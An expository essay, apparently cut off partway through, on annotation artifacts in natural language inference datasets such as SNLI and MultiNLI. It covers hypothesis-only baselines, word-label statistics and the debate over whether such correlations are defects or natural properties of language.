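# Annotation artifacts in natural language inference data: defect or natural property of language, and how to evaluate under each view

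## How the datasets were written and what the hypothesis alone gives away

In natural language inference (NLI), which some researchers call recognising textual entailment, a system receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Researchers have used the task since the mid-2000s to test how well programs handle the meaning of sentences. In the best-known English datasets, certain words in the hypothesis go with certain labels so regularly that a program can often pick the right label without the premise. An annotation artifact is a pattern like this, linking surface features to labels because of how people wrote or labelled the dataset. Researchers disagree about whether such patterns are defects or a normal part of how people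 use language, and the answer affects how they should score NLI systems.

### What counts as entailment

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reproduces in full the instructions for one large dataset. The instructions give an example of each label for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the dogs may not be puppies and may be running for some other reason. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

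A logician would object to the last of these, because two dogs can run through a field while other pets sit on a couch. NLI uses a looser notion than logical entailment, in which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical person who read the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this descriptive approach "entailment by democracy" and accepts it as reasonable for studying how entailment works in everyday language. The exact logical meaning of the labels is still unclear. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) describes the logical properties of the task as "poorly understood and often mischaracterized".

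The label for a pair often depends on whether its two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss a premise about a boat that sank in the Pacific and a hypothesis about a boat that sank in the Atlantic. If both report one sinking, they contradict each other; if there were two boats, the pair is neutral. Neither assumption works as a general rule. If the sentences in every pair are assumed to describe the same event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. Assuming separate events makes contradictions rare, because only sweeping universal claims can then produce them. Bowman and colleagues therefore tied both sentences to a single photograph.

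### How workers wrote the hypotheses

That decision shaped the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman and colleagues took the premises from Flickr30k, an existing set of photo captions. They hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the hypotheses. Each worker read a caption, without the photo, and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The form had a separate field for each, so the three labels came out in almost equal numbers. Bowman and colleagues also gave workers a page of advice against tricks such as reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few had tried. They set no minimum length, and most hypotheses were about seven words long.

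For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the test examples, four other workers then chose a label without knowing the author's. If at least three of the five people agreed on a label, it became the "gold" label. The gold label matched the author's label in 91.2% of cases, and only 2% of pairs got no majority. So the labels are mostly sound, and careless labelling does not explain the patterns that researchers later found in SNLI.

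Photo captions are a narrow kind of English that describes visible scenes and seldom mentions beliefs, times or obligations. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced a second dataset, MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides, telephone conversations and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The procedure was almost the same as for SNLI. A worker read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MultiNLI has two test sets, a "matched" one from those five genres and a "mismatched" one from the other five. Agreement among workers was as high as for SNLI.

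In both datasets, workers were given a label and then wrote a sentence to fit it. They wrote contradictions in a field marked "definitely incorrect", so any habits people have when making up false statements will be associated with that label. Williams and colleagues had already noticed one sign of this. Of the MultiNLI development examples that contained a negation, 48% were contradictions, though no label accounts for much more than a third of the dataset. They also noted that their models did slightly better on sentences with negation and might be using it as a cue.

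### What a classifier can do without the premise

In principle, a hypothesis has no label without a premise. In an example from Tsuchiya (2018), *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, "Two children are swimming in the pool" follows from a premise about two boys swimming in the pool, contradicts one about two women swimming there, and is neutral toward one about two girls playing basketball. If workers had written each kind of sentence equally often for each label, a classifier given only hypotheses could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on the SNLI test set.

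Three groups published results from such classifiers in 2018. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that represents a text as an unordered bag of words and two-word sequences. Without the premise, and with almost no information about word order, it still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one. Two other types of classifier gave similar figures.

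In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) took a neural network built for sentence pairs, removed the half that processed the premise, and trained what remained on ten datasets. This hypothesis-only baseline did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, a much older method that multiplies the probabilities of individual words, to compare SNLI with SICK, a smaller dataset.

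| Source | Classifier | Dataset | Hypothesis alone (%) | Commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | SNLI | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | MultiNLI matched | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | MultiNLI mismatched | 52.3 | 35.2 |
| Poliak and colleagues | Recurrent network | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| Poliak and colleagues | Recurrent network | MultiNLI matched (development set) | 55.5 | 35.5 |
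| Poliak and colleagues | Recurrent network | SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes | SNLI | 63.3 | 34.3 |
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes | SICK | 56.7 | 56.7 |

SICK also draws on Flickr30k captions and its vocabulary is close to SNLI's, but its makers derived the sentences from existing ones by hand-written rules instead of asking people to invent them. Tsuchiya thought this difference might explain why the hypothesis alone predicted the label in SNLI but not in SICK. Size and label balance could also contribute. SICK has 4,500 training pairs against SNLI's 549,367, so a classifier has much less data from which to learn a weak cue, and more than half of SICK's pairs are neutral, which makes always guessing neutral harder to beat. Gururangan and colleagues also point to earlier work in which negation and word overlap predicted the labels in SICK.

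Having people invent sentences on request, which produces what researchers call elicited data, does not explain every case either. Poliak and colleagues found their largest gains on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two elicited datasets in their collection, but their classifier also succeeded on four datasets whose hypotheses were generated in other ways. In one of these, ungrammatical hypotheses tended not to follow from their premises. In another, the hypotheses assert properties of people and things, and the classifier could tell that "Experts were sentient" is true and that "The campaign was sentient" is false. This looks more like knowledge of the world than a quirk of the data, and Poliak and colleagues put it in a different category of bias, one that is "not strictly wrong" as language understanding.

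### Which words go with which label

To find the patterns behind these scores, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). The measure compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The fraction equals the label's share among hypotheses with that word, divided by its share among all hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues report that an SNLI hypothesis containing "sleeping" has a 0.88 probability of being labeled a contradiction. Contradictions make up about a third of the dataset, so the fraction is 0.88 / 0.333, or about 2.64, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is 1.4 bits. If a word occurred equally often under all three labels, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be zero.

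Raw PMI overrates rare words. A word that occurred only five times, always in contradictions, would score log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and outrank "sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing PMI. The rare word's counts become 105, 100 and 100, contradiction's share drops to 0.34, and the score falls to about 0.05 bits. The score of a word with thousands of occurrences barely changes.

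The words at the top of the resulting lists point to several writing habits. For entailment, workers made the premise vaguer. They wrote "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach, and replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". In an example from Gururangan and colleagues' poster for the same study, a worker read that some men and boys were playing frisbee in a grassy area and wrote "People play frisbee outdoors."

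For neutral hypotheses, workers added a detail that the premise neither confirmed nor ruled out. This was often an adjective such as "tall", "sad" or "popular", a superlative, or a reason or purpose. For example, when the premise described a group of athletes huddled together, one worker wrote that they were huddled together "because they are working together". In Poliak and colleagues' counts, a hypothesis containing "tall" is neutral with a probability of 0.93, and one containing "because" with a probability of 0.83.

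Contradictions have the most conspicuous vocabulary. The obvious way to contradict a caption is to negate it, using words like "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Given a caption about a man in a red cap, one worker wrote "Nobody wears a cap". "Sleeping" contradicts almost any caption, because most photographs show people doing something they couldn't do asleep. "Cat" is common in contradictions because many of the pictures show dogs. For example, "Three dogs racing on racetrack" became "Three cats race on a track".

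In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted two-word sequences in the SNLI training data. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always with the label contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times and "a cat" 1,718 times, with contradiction at 86% and 85%. These associations are strong, but even "is sleeping" appears in well under 1% of hypotheses, so no short list of words could produce a score of 67%. The classifier adds up many small cues, which fits Gururangan and colleagues' view that workers used a variety of shortcuts.

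Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Writers can produce a neutral hypothesis by adding a detail, which makes the sentence longer, while a quick way to produce an entailment is to delete part of the premise. The effect of length is weaker in MultiNLI.

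### Easy and Hard examples

A classifier that succeeds without the premise shows that the cues are in the data. To see how much of the reported progress might rest on them, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into Easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and Hard examples, which it had labelled incorrectly. They then retrained three leading models of the time on both premise and hypothesis and tested them on each subset. The best of the three, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The overall score is much closer to the Easy score because about two thirds of the test set is Easy. The other two models dropped slightly more, to 71.3% and 69.4% on the Hard examples. On the matched MultiNLI test set, DIIN scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on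 the Hard examples.

Tsuchiya had the same idea independently and split SNLI with the Naive Bayes classifier. Of two simpler neural models, one scored 87.8% on the easy part and 57.8% on the hard part, and the other scored 90.1% and 65.6%. The models in both studies still did better than guessing. They got well over half of the hard examples right, so they were making some use of the premise. A drop in score is also expected on examples selected because another model failed on them, and the Hard subset has drawn criticism for patterns of its own.

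The three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested date from 2016 to 2018, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. The cues are still in SNLI, however. When Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on the dataset in 2025, it reached 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with the premise.

Dataset builders also still test models on the hypothesis alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that without the premise, two models of 27 billion parameters had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of only 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% it gives for random guessing. It takes this as evidence that the data are robust against simple artifacts. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the models had trained on the dataset's own hypotheses, because a model cannot exploit a link between words and labels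 that it has had no chance to learn.

### Two readings of one correlation

Gururangan and colleagues concluded from their results that the field had overestimated its models. They wrote that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect but are "a problem with the sample distribution", which leans towards certain kinds of entailment, contradiction and neutral sentence. Poliak and colleagues had nearly the same numbers, but wrote that label-specific words do not invalidate the datasets and are unsurprising, since people who answer the same open question tend to repeat one another.

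The association between "nobody" and contradiction in SNLI is undisputed, but it can be interpreted in three ways. On the removal view, it is a flaw in the sample, caused by paying strangers to write false captions quickly. DIIN's 86.5% then overstates the model's ability, and its 72.7% on the Hard subset is nearer the truth. On the natural-property view, the association reflects how people write when they want to deny something, so a system that learns it has learned something about language. The 86.5% is then a fair score for text of this kind, and the Hard subset is an odd selection of cases in which the usual expectations fail. On the causal-role view, the answer can differ from one feature to another, depending on whether changing the feature would change the correct label.

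## The case for treating the regularities as defects

Every SNLI pair that contains "nobody" may be labeled correctly, so anyone who calls the word's link to contradiction a flaw has to explain what is wrong with it. Early work on artifacts relied mostly on intuition. Researchers called the link between "cat" and contradiction spurious, for example, because it looked accidental. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general rule instead, arguing that in a task meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious, whether or not it looks accidental.

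### Meaning comes from combinations

The argument starts from the premise that readers build a sentence's meaning from many pieces, each of which reveals little about the whole. "Amazing" is a word of praise, yet a hostile film review can contain it. The reviewer may negate it, use it sarcastically, or use it to express disbelief. Competent speakers therefore do not judge a review by that one word. A program that does has learned which words reviewers tend to choose, which Gardner and colleagues call "extra-linguistic", and it may still have learned nothing about how words combine.

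They concede that the correlation is real and often useful. Film reviews containing "amazing" are more likely than not to be positive, and someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use that. They object when the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. The word is then a "red herring", because a high score could come from word counts alone. This form of the removal view does not depend on writers being careless or hurried, so it covers reviews that people wrote for their own reasons as well as captions written for a dataset.

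There is also some reason to expect a model to learn a simple solution where one exists. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) define sensitivity as the number of separate parts of an input that could each be changed, on their own, to change the label. Simple word-based classifiers can only express functions of limited sensitivity, and Hahn and colleagues argue that standard learning methods generally favour such functions. They estimated sensitivity for 15 tasks and found it higher in GLUE, a collection of harder benchmarks that includes NLI, than in simple text classification.

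Gardner and colleagues argue that randomly sampled datasets almost never contain two examples that differ in a single word, so the data do not show how often changing one word changes the label. A learner that prefers simple rules can then fit the data with a rule that is less sensitive to such changes than the true one.

### The definition of a competency problem

A competency problem is a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. Let x_i stand for the presence of feature i, such as the word "amazing", and y for a label. The condition is that for every feature and every label,

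p(y | x_i) = 1 / (number of labels)

The probability is one half with two labels and one third with NLI's three. The name alludes to linguists' term "competence", which here means people's ability to understand almost any well-formed sentence of their language.

The formula assumes that all labels are equally common, which is nearly true of SNLI. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the argument also works if we require independence instead of uniformity. Independence means that each label keeps its overall share whichever word is present. This requirement would suit a dataset with unequal labels, such as SICK.

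Four very short reviews are enough to make a competency problem: "good" (positive), "not good" (negative), "bad" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each of the three words appears once with each label, so neither label is favoured by any single word. A Naive Bayes classifier can therefore only guess, while a reader who combines the words gets all four right. The definition appeals to people who build tests because, if a dataset satisfies it, a score above chance has to come from some use of word combinations.

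The use may still be shallow, since a program could memorise the phrase "not bad" as a unit. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is "somewhat arbitrary", and they use single words for most of their analysis. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that the same reasoning applies beyond single words, because a context can reverse "very good" just as it can reverse "good".

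### How selective writing skews a dataset

To study how human writers affect such a task, Gardner and colleagues model writing examples as drawing drafts and discarding some of them. Each draft comes from an ideal source with two labels, in which the competency condition holds. If a draft contains feature i and has the unwanted label, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. The writer keeps all other drafts. For example, if the feature is "amazing" and the unwanted label is "negative", a high r keeps most negative reviews containing "amazing" out of the dataset.

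The skew follows in a few steps. Let f be the probability that a draft from the ideal source contains the feature, and let A be the probability that an example in the finished dataset has both the feature and the wanted label. A draft has both with probability f/2, and the writer keeps it. With probability f/2 it has the feature and the unwanted label, and in a fraction r of those cases the writer starts again, with the same chance A of ending up with both. So

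A = f/2 + (f r/2) A, which gives A = f / (2 − f r)

Let B be the probability that a finished example contains the feature at all, whatever its label. The writer now also keeps a fraction 1 − r of the drafts with the unwanted label:

B = f/2 + (f/2)(1 − r) + (f r/2) B, which gives B = (2f − f r) / (2 − f r)

The share of the wanted label among finished examples with the feature is A divided by B:

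p(y | x_i) = 1 / (2 − r)

The frequency f cancels, so the same habit skews rare and common words equally. The share is one half when r = 0 and approaches 1 as r does. When r = 0.5, it is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For example, if 200 drafts contain "amazing", 100 positive and 100 negative, and the writer discards 50 of the negative ones, 100 of the remaining 150 are positive.

Collecting more examples does not help. If n examples contain the word, the observed share varies around 1/(2 − r) with variance

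(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

(*Competency Problems* prints this with the fraction mistakenly squared, which makes the spread too small. The argument still holds, because the variance is proportional to 1/n either way.) With r = 0.5 and 100 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.047, so the observed share will usually lie between 0.57 and 0.76. With 10,000 examples, it will usually lie between 0.66 and 0.68. The larger sample narrows the range around 0.67 without moving it closer to 0.5.

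More data makes even small habits detectable. A writer who discards only one unwanted draft in ten produces a share of 0.526, which is hard to distinguish from 0.5 with a few hundred examples but easy with tens of thousands. If the same writers produce the training and test examples, as in SNLI, a model that has learned the skew also benefits from it on the test.

Hiring more writers only partly solves the problem. Gardner and colleagues reason that if each writer has different habits, the habits will tend to cancel out. Habits that most writers share will remain, and these can come from the instructions, social stereotypes or how often people use certain words. SNLI had about 2,500 writers, so its strongest patterns probably come from shared habits.

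The model's inventors say that it describes results, not how writers think. SNLI's workers wrote to a given label and did not reject drafts, but we can still calculate the rejection rate that would produce an observed pattern. If a writer discards drafts with either of two unwanted labels at rate r, the same counting gives a share of 1/(3 − 2r) for the third label. Poliak and colleagues reported a share of 0.88 for "sleeping" and contradiction, which corresponds to an r of about 0.93, as if the writers had discarded about 93% of the entailed and neutral hypotheses that mentioned sleeping.

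### A significance test for every word

The model leads to a statistical test. Suppose that a word favours no label. Its share of any one label should then differ from p₀, which is 1/3 in NLI, only by chance. Gardner and colleagues measure the difference in standard errors:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of times the word occurs. They ran the test on about 28,000 distinct words in SNLI. At the usual 1% significance level, about 280 would look suspicious by chance. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. This lowers the chance of a false alarm for any one word to 0.01/28,000, about one in 2.8 million, and z has to exceed roughly 4.96.

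The threshold is lower for more common words. For a word that occurs 100 times, the standard error is √((1/3 × 2/3)/100), or 0.047. The threshold is 0.333 + 4.96 × 0.047, so the word counts as an artifact once about 57% of its occurrences share a label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the standard error is a tenth as large, and the threshold is about 36%.

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by PMI, which in a dataset with balanced labels is equivalent to ranking them by p̂, the share of a word's examples that have a given label. Common words that only slightly favor one label rank low on that measure. The z-test also accounts for how frequent a word is, and it flags far more deviations in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues mark familiar words such as "nobody" and "outdoors", as well as "vacation" and "competition" for neutral. But the two words with the highest z for neutral are "for"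 and "to", and the word with the highest z for entailment is "there".

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, later scored the words in SNLI's hypotheses separately from those in its premises. "Outside" scored 102.2 for entailment, "sleeping" 92.9 and "nobody" 68.4 for contradiction, and "tall" 52.7 for neutral. They also tested features other than words. One of these, whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, scored 117.3 for entailment. The prediction of a hypothesis-only classifier, used as a single feature, scored above 420 for each label.

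The table below uses the counts of two-word sequences that Román Jaimes published for SNLI to show how the test treats strong and weak associations. The last two columns apply the formula to those counts, keeping the cut-off of 4.96 for simplicity. A proper correction would be stricter, because there are more distinct word pairs than words, but all four pairs would still pass.

| Word pair | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | Share needed to cross the threshold | z |
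|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 39% | 60 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 37% | 68 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 35% | 33 |
| man is | 56,721 | 36% | 34% | 13 |

The word pair "in the" gets more than half the score of "nobody is", although it raises the probability of contradiction by only nine points. Román Jaimes considers it clearly uninformative and designed a different measure partly to exclude such pairs. But under the definition of a competency problem, it is an artifact like any other. The two positions differ over whether people who want to remove artifacts should worry about every detectable correlation with a label or only those strong enough to be worth exploiting.

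The test cannot settle that, because z depends on both how strongly a word is associated with a label and how often the word occurs. A word that occurred a million times would cross the threshold if 33.6% of its occurrences had the same label. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on a random 24% of SNLI's training data, they found many fewer artifacts, though the writers' habits were the same. The number of words above the threshold is therefore a poor basis for comparing datasets of different sizes. The formula also treats occurrences as independent, but each SNLI worker wrote more than 200 hypotheses on average and could repeat a favourite phrase. As a result, the stated probability of a false alarm is too low for words close to the threshold, though this makes no practical difference for "sleeping".

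Other dataset builders have since adopted the test, with varying cut-offs. *CKBP v2* (2023), an evaluation set of plausible and implausible commonsense statements, uses the same 1% level and correction and reports 83 artifacts among 3,852 words, which it describes as few. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark about characters' mental states, uses a much looser cut-off of 1.96 in either direction. It reports that 1.16% of the words in its answer options are biased, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three similar benchmarks. At that cut-off, chance would mark about 5% of the reasonably common words in a perfectly balanced dataset as biased, so these percentages are weak evidence of which benchmark is cleaner.

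### What trained models do with a single word

A bias of a few percentage points in the data would matter less if models did not learn it. Gardner and colleagues therefore tested two modestly sized language models, ALBERT-base trained on SNLI and RoBERTa-base trained on RTE, an older entailment dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. They took all words that occurred at least 20 times and assigned each to the label for which its z was highest. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest.

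Each model received every word by itself, once as a premise with an empty hypothesis and once as a hypothesis with an empty premise. They averaged the probability the model gave the label in the two cases and compared the two groups of words. On SNLI, the probability was higher for the high-scoring words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, where they reported only entailment, the difference was 2.2 points. They attributed the smaller effect to RTE's size.

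So ALBERT had learned the associations, including those of ordinary words such as "for" and "near". It is less clear whether it relies on them when it reads a full pair. Gardner and colleagues note that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in context. They used them because swapping words inside real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense. Arguably, a model given only one word has nothing better to use than its past experience of that word. A person who had read all of SNLI and then saw only "nobody" would also guess contradiction. To show harm, supporters of the removal view need evidence that a model still predicts the label associated with a word when the rest of the pair supports a different label.

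Both models date from 2019, but a different kind of test gives some evidence that surface wording still affects newer ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider et al., 2026) compared models' internal representations of a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that shared most of its words but meant something else. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the original sentence was often closer to the one with shared words than to the paraphrase. The problem was smaller in the later layers but did not disappear.

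Models trained specifically to represent similarity of meaning were nearly perfect when the sentences differed in a name or other entity, but did much worse when only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation had changed. This finding concerns overlap between sentences and involves no labels, so it cannot confirm the result for single words. It does make that result harder to dismiss as a weakness of small, old models.

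### From "no word settles the label" to "no word is informative"

Gardner and colleagues base their definition on the claim that each piece of a sentence is "largely uninformative about the meaning of the whole", which they consider neither new nor controversial. Their examples support the claim that no word determines the label, since any word can appear in some context where the label is different. Their definition is stricter, because it requires that no word change the probability of a label at all.

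The second claim does not follow from the first. If 900 of 1,000 reviews containing "amazing" are positive, the word doesn't determine whether a review is positive, but it raises the probability from one half to nine tenths. The probability would stay at one half only if reviewers negated or mocked "amazing" exactly as often as they meant it, and the way words combine doesn't require that.

A vote among three people shows the same thing without any language. Suppose each person votes yes or no at random and the majority wins. No single vote decides the outcome, since the other two can always overrule it. But someone who learns that the first person voted yes can predict a yes with 75% confidence, because the prediction fails only if both of the others vote no. In the four-review example with "good" and "bad", the result also depends on a combination of parts, but a single word gives no information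 about it. Whether NLI is more like the vote or the reviews depends on how often people use words in which ways, so we cannot settle it by arguing from the nature of meaning.

The derivation of the rejection model doesn't show that the regularities are defects either, because it assumes a uniform distribution and attributes every departure from it to the writer. A word with a 67% share could come from a neutral source and a writer who discards half of the unwanted drafts, or from an unbiased writer working in a language where the word goes with that label two times out of three. Both processes produce identical data, so a high z is good evidence that the share is not one third, but not of which process is responsible.

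Some of the features that Wu and colleagues counted as unrelated to the task correlate with the label partly because of what sentences mean. A hypothesis that uses only words from the premise usually follows from it, because deleting part of a true caption tends to leave a true caption. Gururangan and colleagues found such complete overlap in 8.8% of SNLI's entailments but in only 0.2% of the other pairs. Complete overlap doesn't guarantee entailment. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from "The doctor was paid by the actor" but does not follow from it. Still, some of the correlation would probably appear even in a dataset made by perfectly impartial writers.

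Gardner and colleagues make an exception of this sort themselves. They also applied the test to deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or to the noun before it, using the verb and preposition together as the feature. "Have" followed by "of" almost always goes with one answer, but in a footnote they decline to call this an artifact, because grammar nearly dictates the answer. That seems right, but it means they needed knowledge of English as well as the statistics to decide which correlations were spurious.

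The definition is easier to defend as a rule for building tests. Eisenstein observes that the principle is both an assumption about language and a requirement for datasets, and the requirement can hold without the assumption. Teachers who write multiple-choice exams spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D so that a pupil who always picks B gains nothing. They don't need a theory about B to do this. Similarly, a researcher can balance "nobody" across the labels, whatever its natural distribution, so that a model has to use the premise. This reading also fits the concession about film reviews, because whether a correlation counts as a defect then depends on the purpose of the test.

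This argument supports a narrower conclusion than supporters of removal often draw. A high score on a test that fails the rule doesn't prove understanding, because a model can get that score in other ways, but a model that uses the correlation may still understand. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that even an ideal reader relies on "not", which is necessary but not sufficient for the right answer. Eisenstein constructs a case in which no word is informative on its own, yet the label still depends on the words.

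A dataset that satisfies the rule, with "nobody" equally common under all three labels, may be quite unlike the text that a system handles in use, which would make a score on it a poor estimate of accuracy on that text. The rule is also hard to satisfy. After Wu and colleagues generated and filtered a new version of SNLI for this purpose, its worst features still scored about 17, more than three times the cut-off. How much of the remaining association is a flaw depends on how often "nobody" occurs in true, false and undecided statements that people make outside an annotation task.

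## The case for treating the regularities as a natural property of language

Readers constantly assume things that a text doesn't state. For example, someone who reads that a friend received a gift will normally assume the friend was pleased. Schwartz and Stanovsky consider such assumptions part of understanding language, which is one of their two reasons for opposing efforts to balance datasets. They claim that correlations between words and labels in large training sets are "inevitable" and "to some extent even desired".

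Whether curators can remove a regularity is a separate question from whether they should. Typing errors are inevitable in any large collection of text, although nobody wants them. A curator could easily delete every sentence that names the current US president, but a model trained on the remaining text would know less.

### Balancing words, then pairs of words

Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the inevitability of such regularities with a training set of four short opinions: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each of the four words occurs twice, once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition for a competency problem. A model can fit the set by learning that "not" reverses the sentiment of the next word and "very" does not, or by memorising the four pairs.

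Both methods get every training example right, but they give different answers to new phrases. A model that has memorised the pairs will wrongly label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". It will have to guess the label for "good" alone, which contains no familiar pair.

A curator could also balance pairs of words, for example by adding "not very good", labeled negative, so that "very good" occurs once with each label. Schwartz and Stanovsky show what happens when balancing goes too far using the XOR function, which returns 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they match.

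| Input | Correct label | Label of the example added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

When each input appears only with its correct label, neither digit on its own gives any information about the label, because a 0 or a 1 in either position occurs once with each label. The two digits together determine the label. To balance the pairs of digits as well, the curator has to add each input again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. Similarly, if the longest document in a text dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the labels.

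### Is there a workable middle?

These examples show that a curator can balance too little or too much, but not that every amount in between fails. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a "sweet spot" exists and whether any method could find it.

In principle, a dataset can be balanced for pairs of features as well as single features and still contain a rule that a model can learn. XOR can't show this, because its only pair of digits is the entire input. Suppose instead that the input has three digits and the label is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Knowing one or two digits leaves the label at fifty-fifty, since the remaining digits can still change it, but knowing all three determines it. A model can therefore learn the rule even though the dataset is balanced for single digits and for pairs.

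Real text has too many possible word pairs for most of them to be balanced exactly across labels. SNLI's roughly 28,000 distinct words could form about 392 million pairs, but the dataset has only about 549,000 training examples, and a pair must occur at least three times to be spread evenly over three labels. A looser standard could ignore rare pairs, since Gardner and colleagues' test would not flag a pair that occurs once, but a large model may still memorise such a pair.

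Schwartz and Stanovsky also cite datasets built with adversarial filtering, which removes examples that are easy for a chosen model. On HellaSWAG, where a system picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, accuracy rose from 47% for the first models to 93% for later ones. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, it rose from 79% to 90%. They describe this as an arms race in which larger models learn subtler correlations. The scores are weak evidence for that, because they would also rise if the models had become better at the task.

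*Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) provides more direct evidence. One of its datasets was Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which people wrote examples that a model got wrong. Reif and Schwartz trained a hypothesis-only model on ANLI and removed the training examples where it had least confidence in the correct label, which left about 82% of the training data. They then trained a larger model on both the premises and hypotheses of the remaining examples. This model scored 16.0% on test examples of the kind they had removed, compared with 34.9% after training on the full dataset. Training on a random subset of the same reduced size gave 34.1%, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the drop.

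Guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so a score of 16% suggests that the model had learned patterns that pointed to the wrong label. This suggests that even a dataset designed to defeat shortcuts contained some. But Reif and Schwartz made those patterns stronger by removing the counterexamples, so their result doesn't measure how far a model trained on all of ANLI would rely on them.

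This later work still treats the correlations as inevitable but does not defend them as useful. Reif and Schwartz want models that overcome them, and argue that filtering hinders this by hiding the patterns from researchers. Someone can therefore share the goal of the removal view and still doubt that cleaning data will achieve it.

Inevitability is also a poor reason to leave a particular correlation in place. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, had already answered a similar argument: the impossibility of perfection "does not entail the impossibility of improvement". Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some correlations and help models generalise. If a curator can spread "nobody" evenly over the labels, doing so is still worthwhile even though thousands of weaker cues will remain. An argument for leaving the correlation in place has to rest on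 the claim that some correlations are desirable.

### Fallback meanings

The argument starts from how little people say explicitly. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite estimates that a text states only 12% of the information it conveys. They connect this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that cooperative speakers give no more information than the conversation requires. Speakers leave out what they expect listeners to fill in, and a listener who can't fill it in won't understand them.

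Their main example is the question "who is the president of the U.S.?" The answer is Donald Trump if the conversation is about 2019, and the fictional Josiah Bartlet if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*. With no context, the sensible answer when they wrote in 2022 was Joe Biden. This is a fallback meaning, the default reading people give to words when the context doesn't settle their meaning. Defaults can go out of date, as this one did in January 2025.

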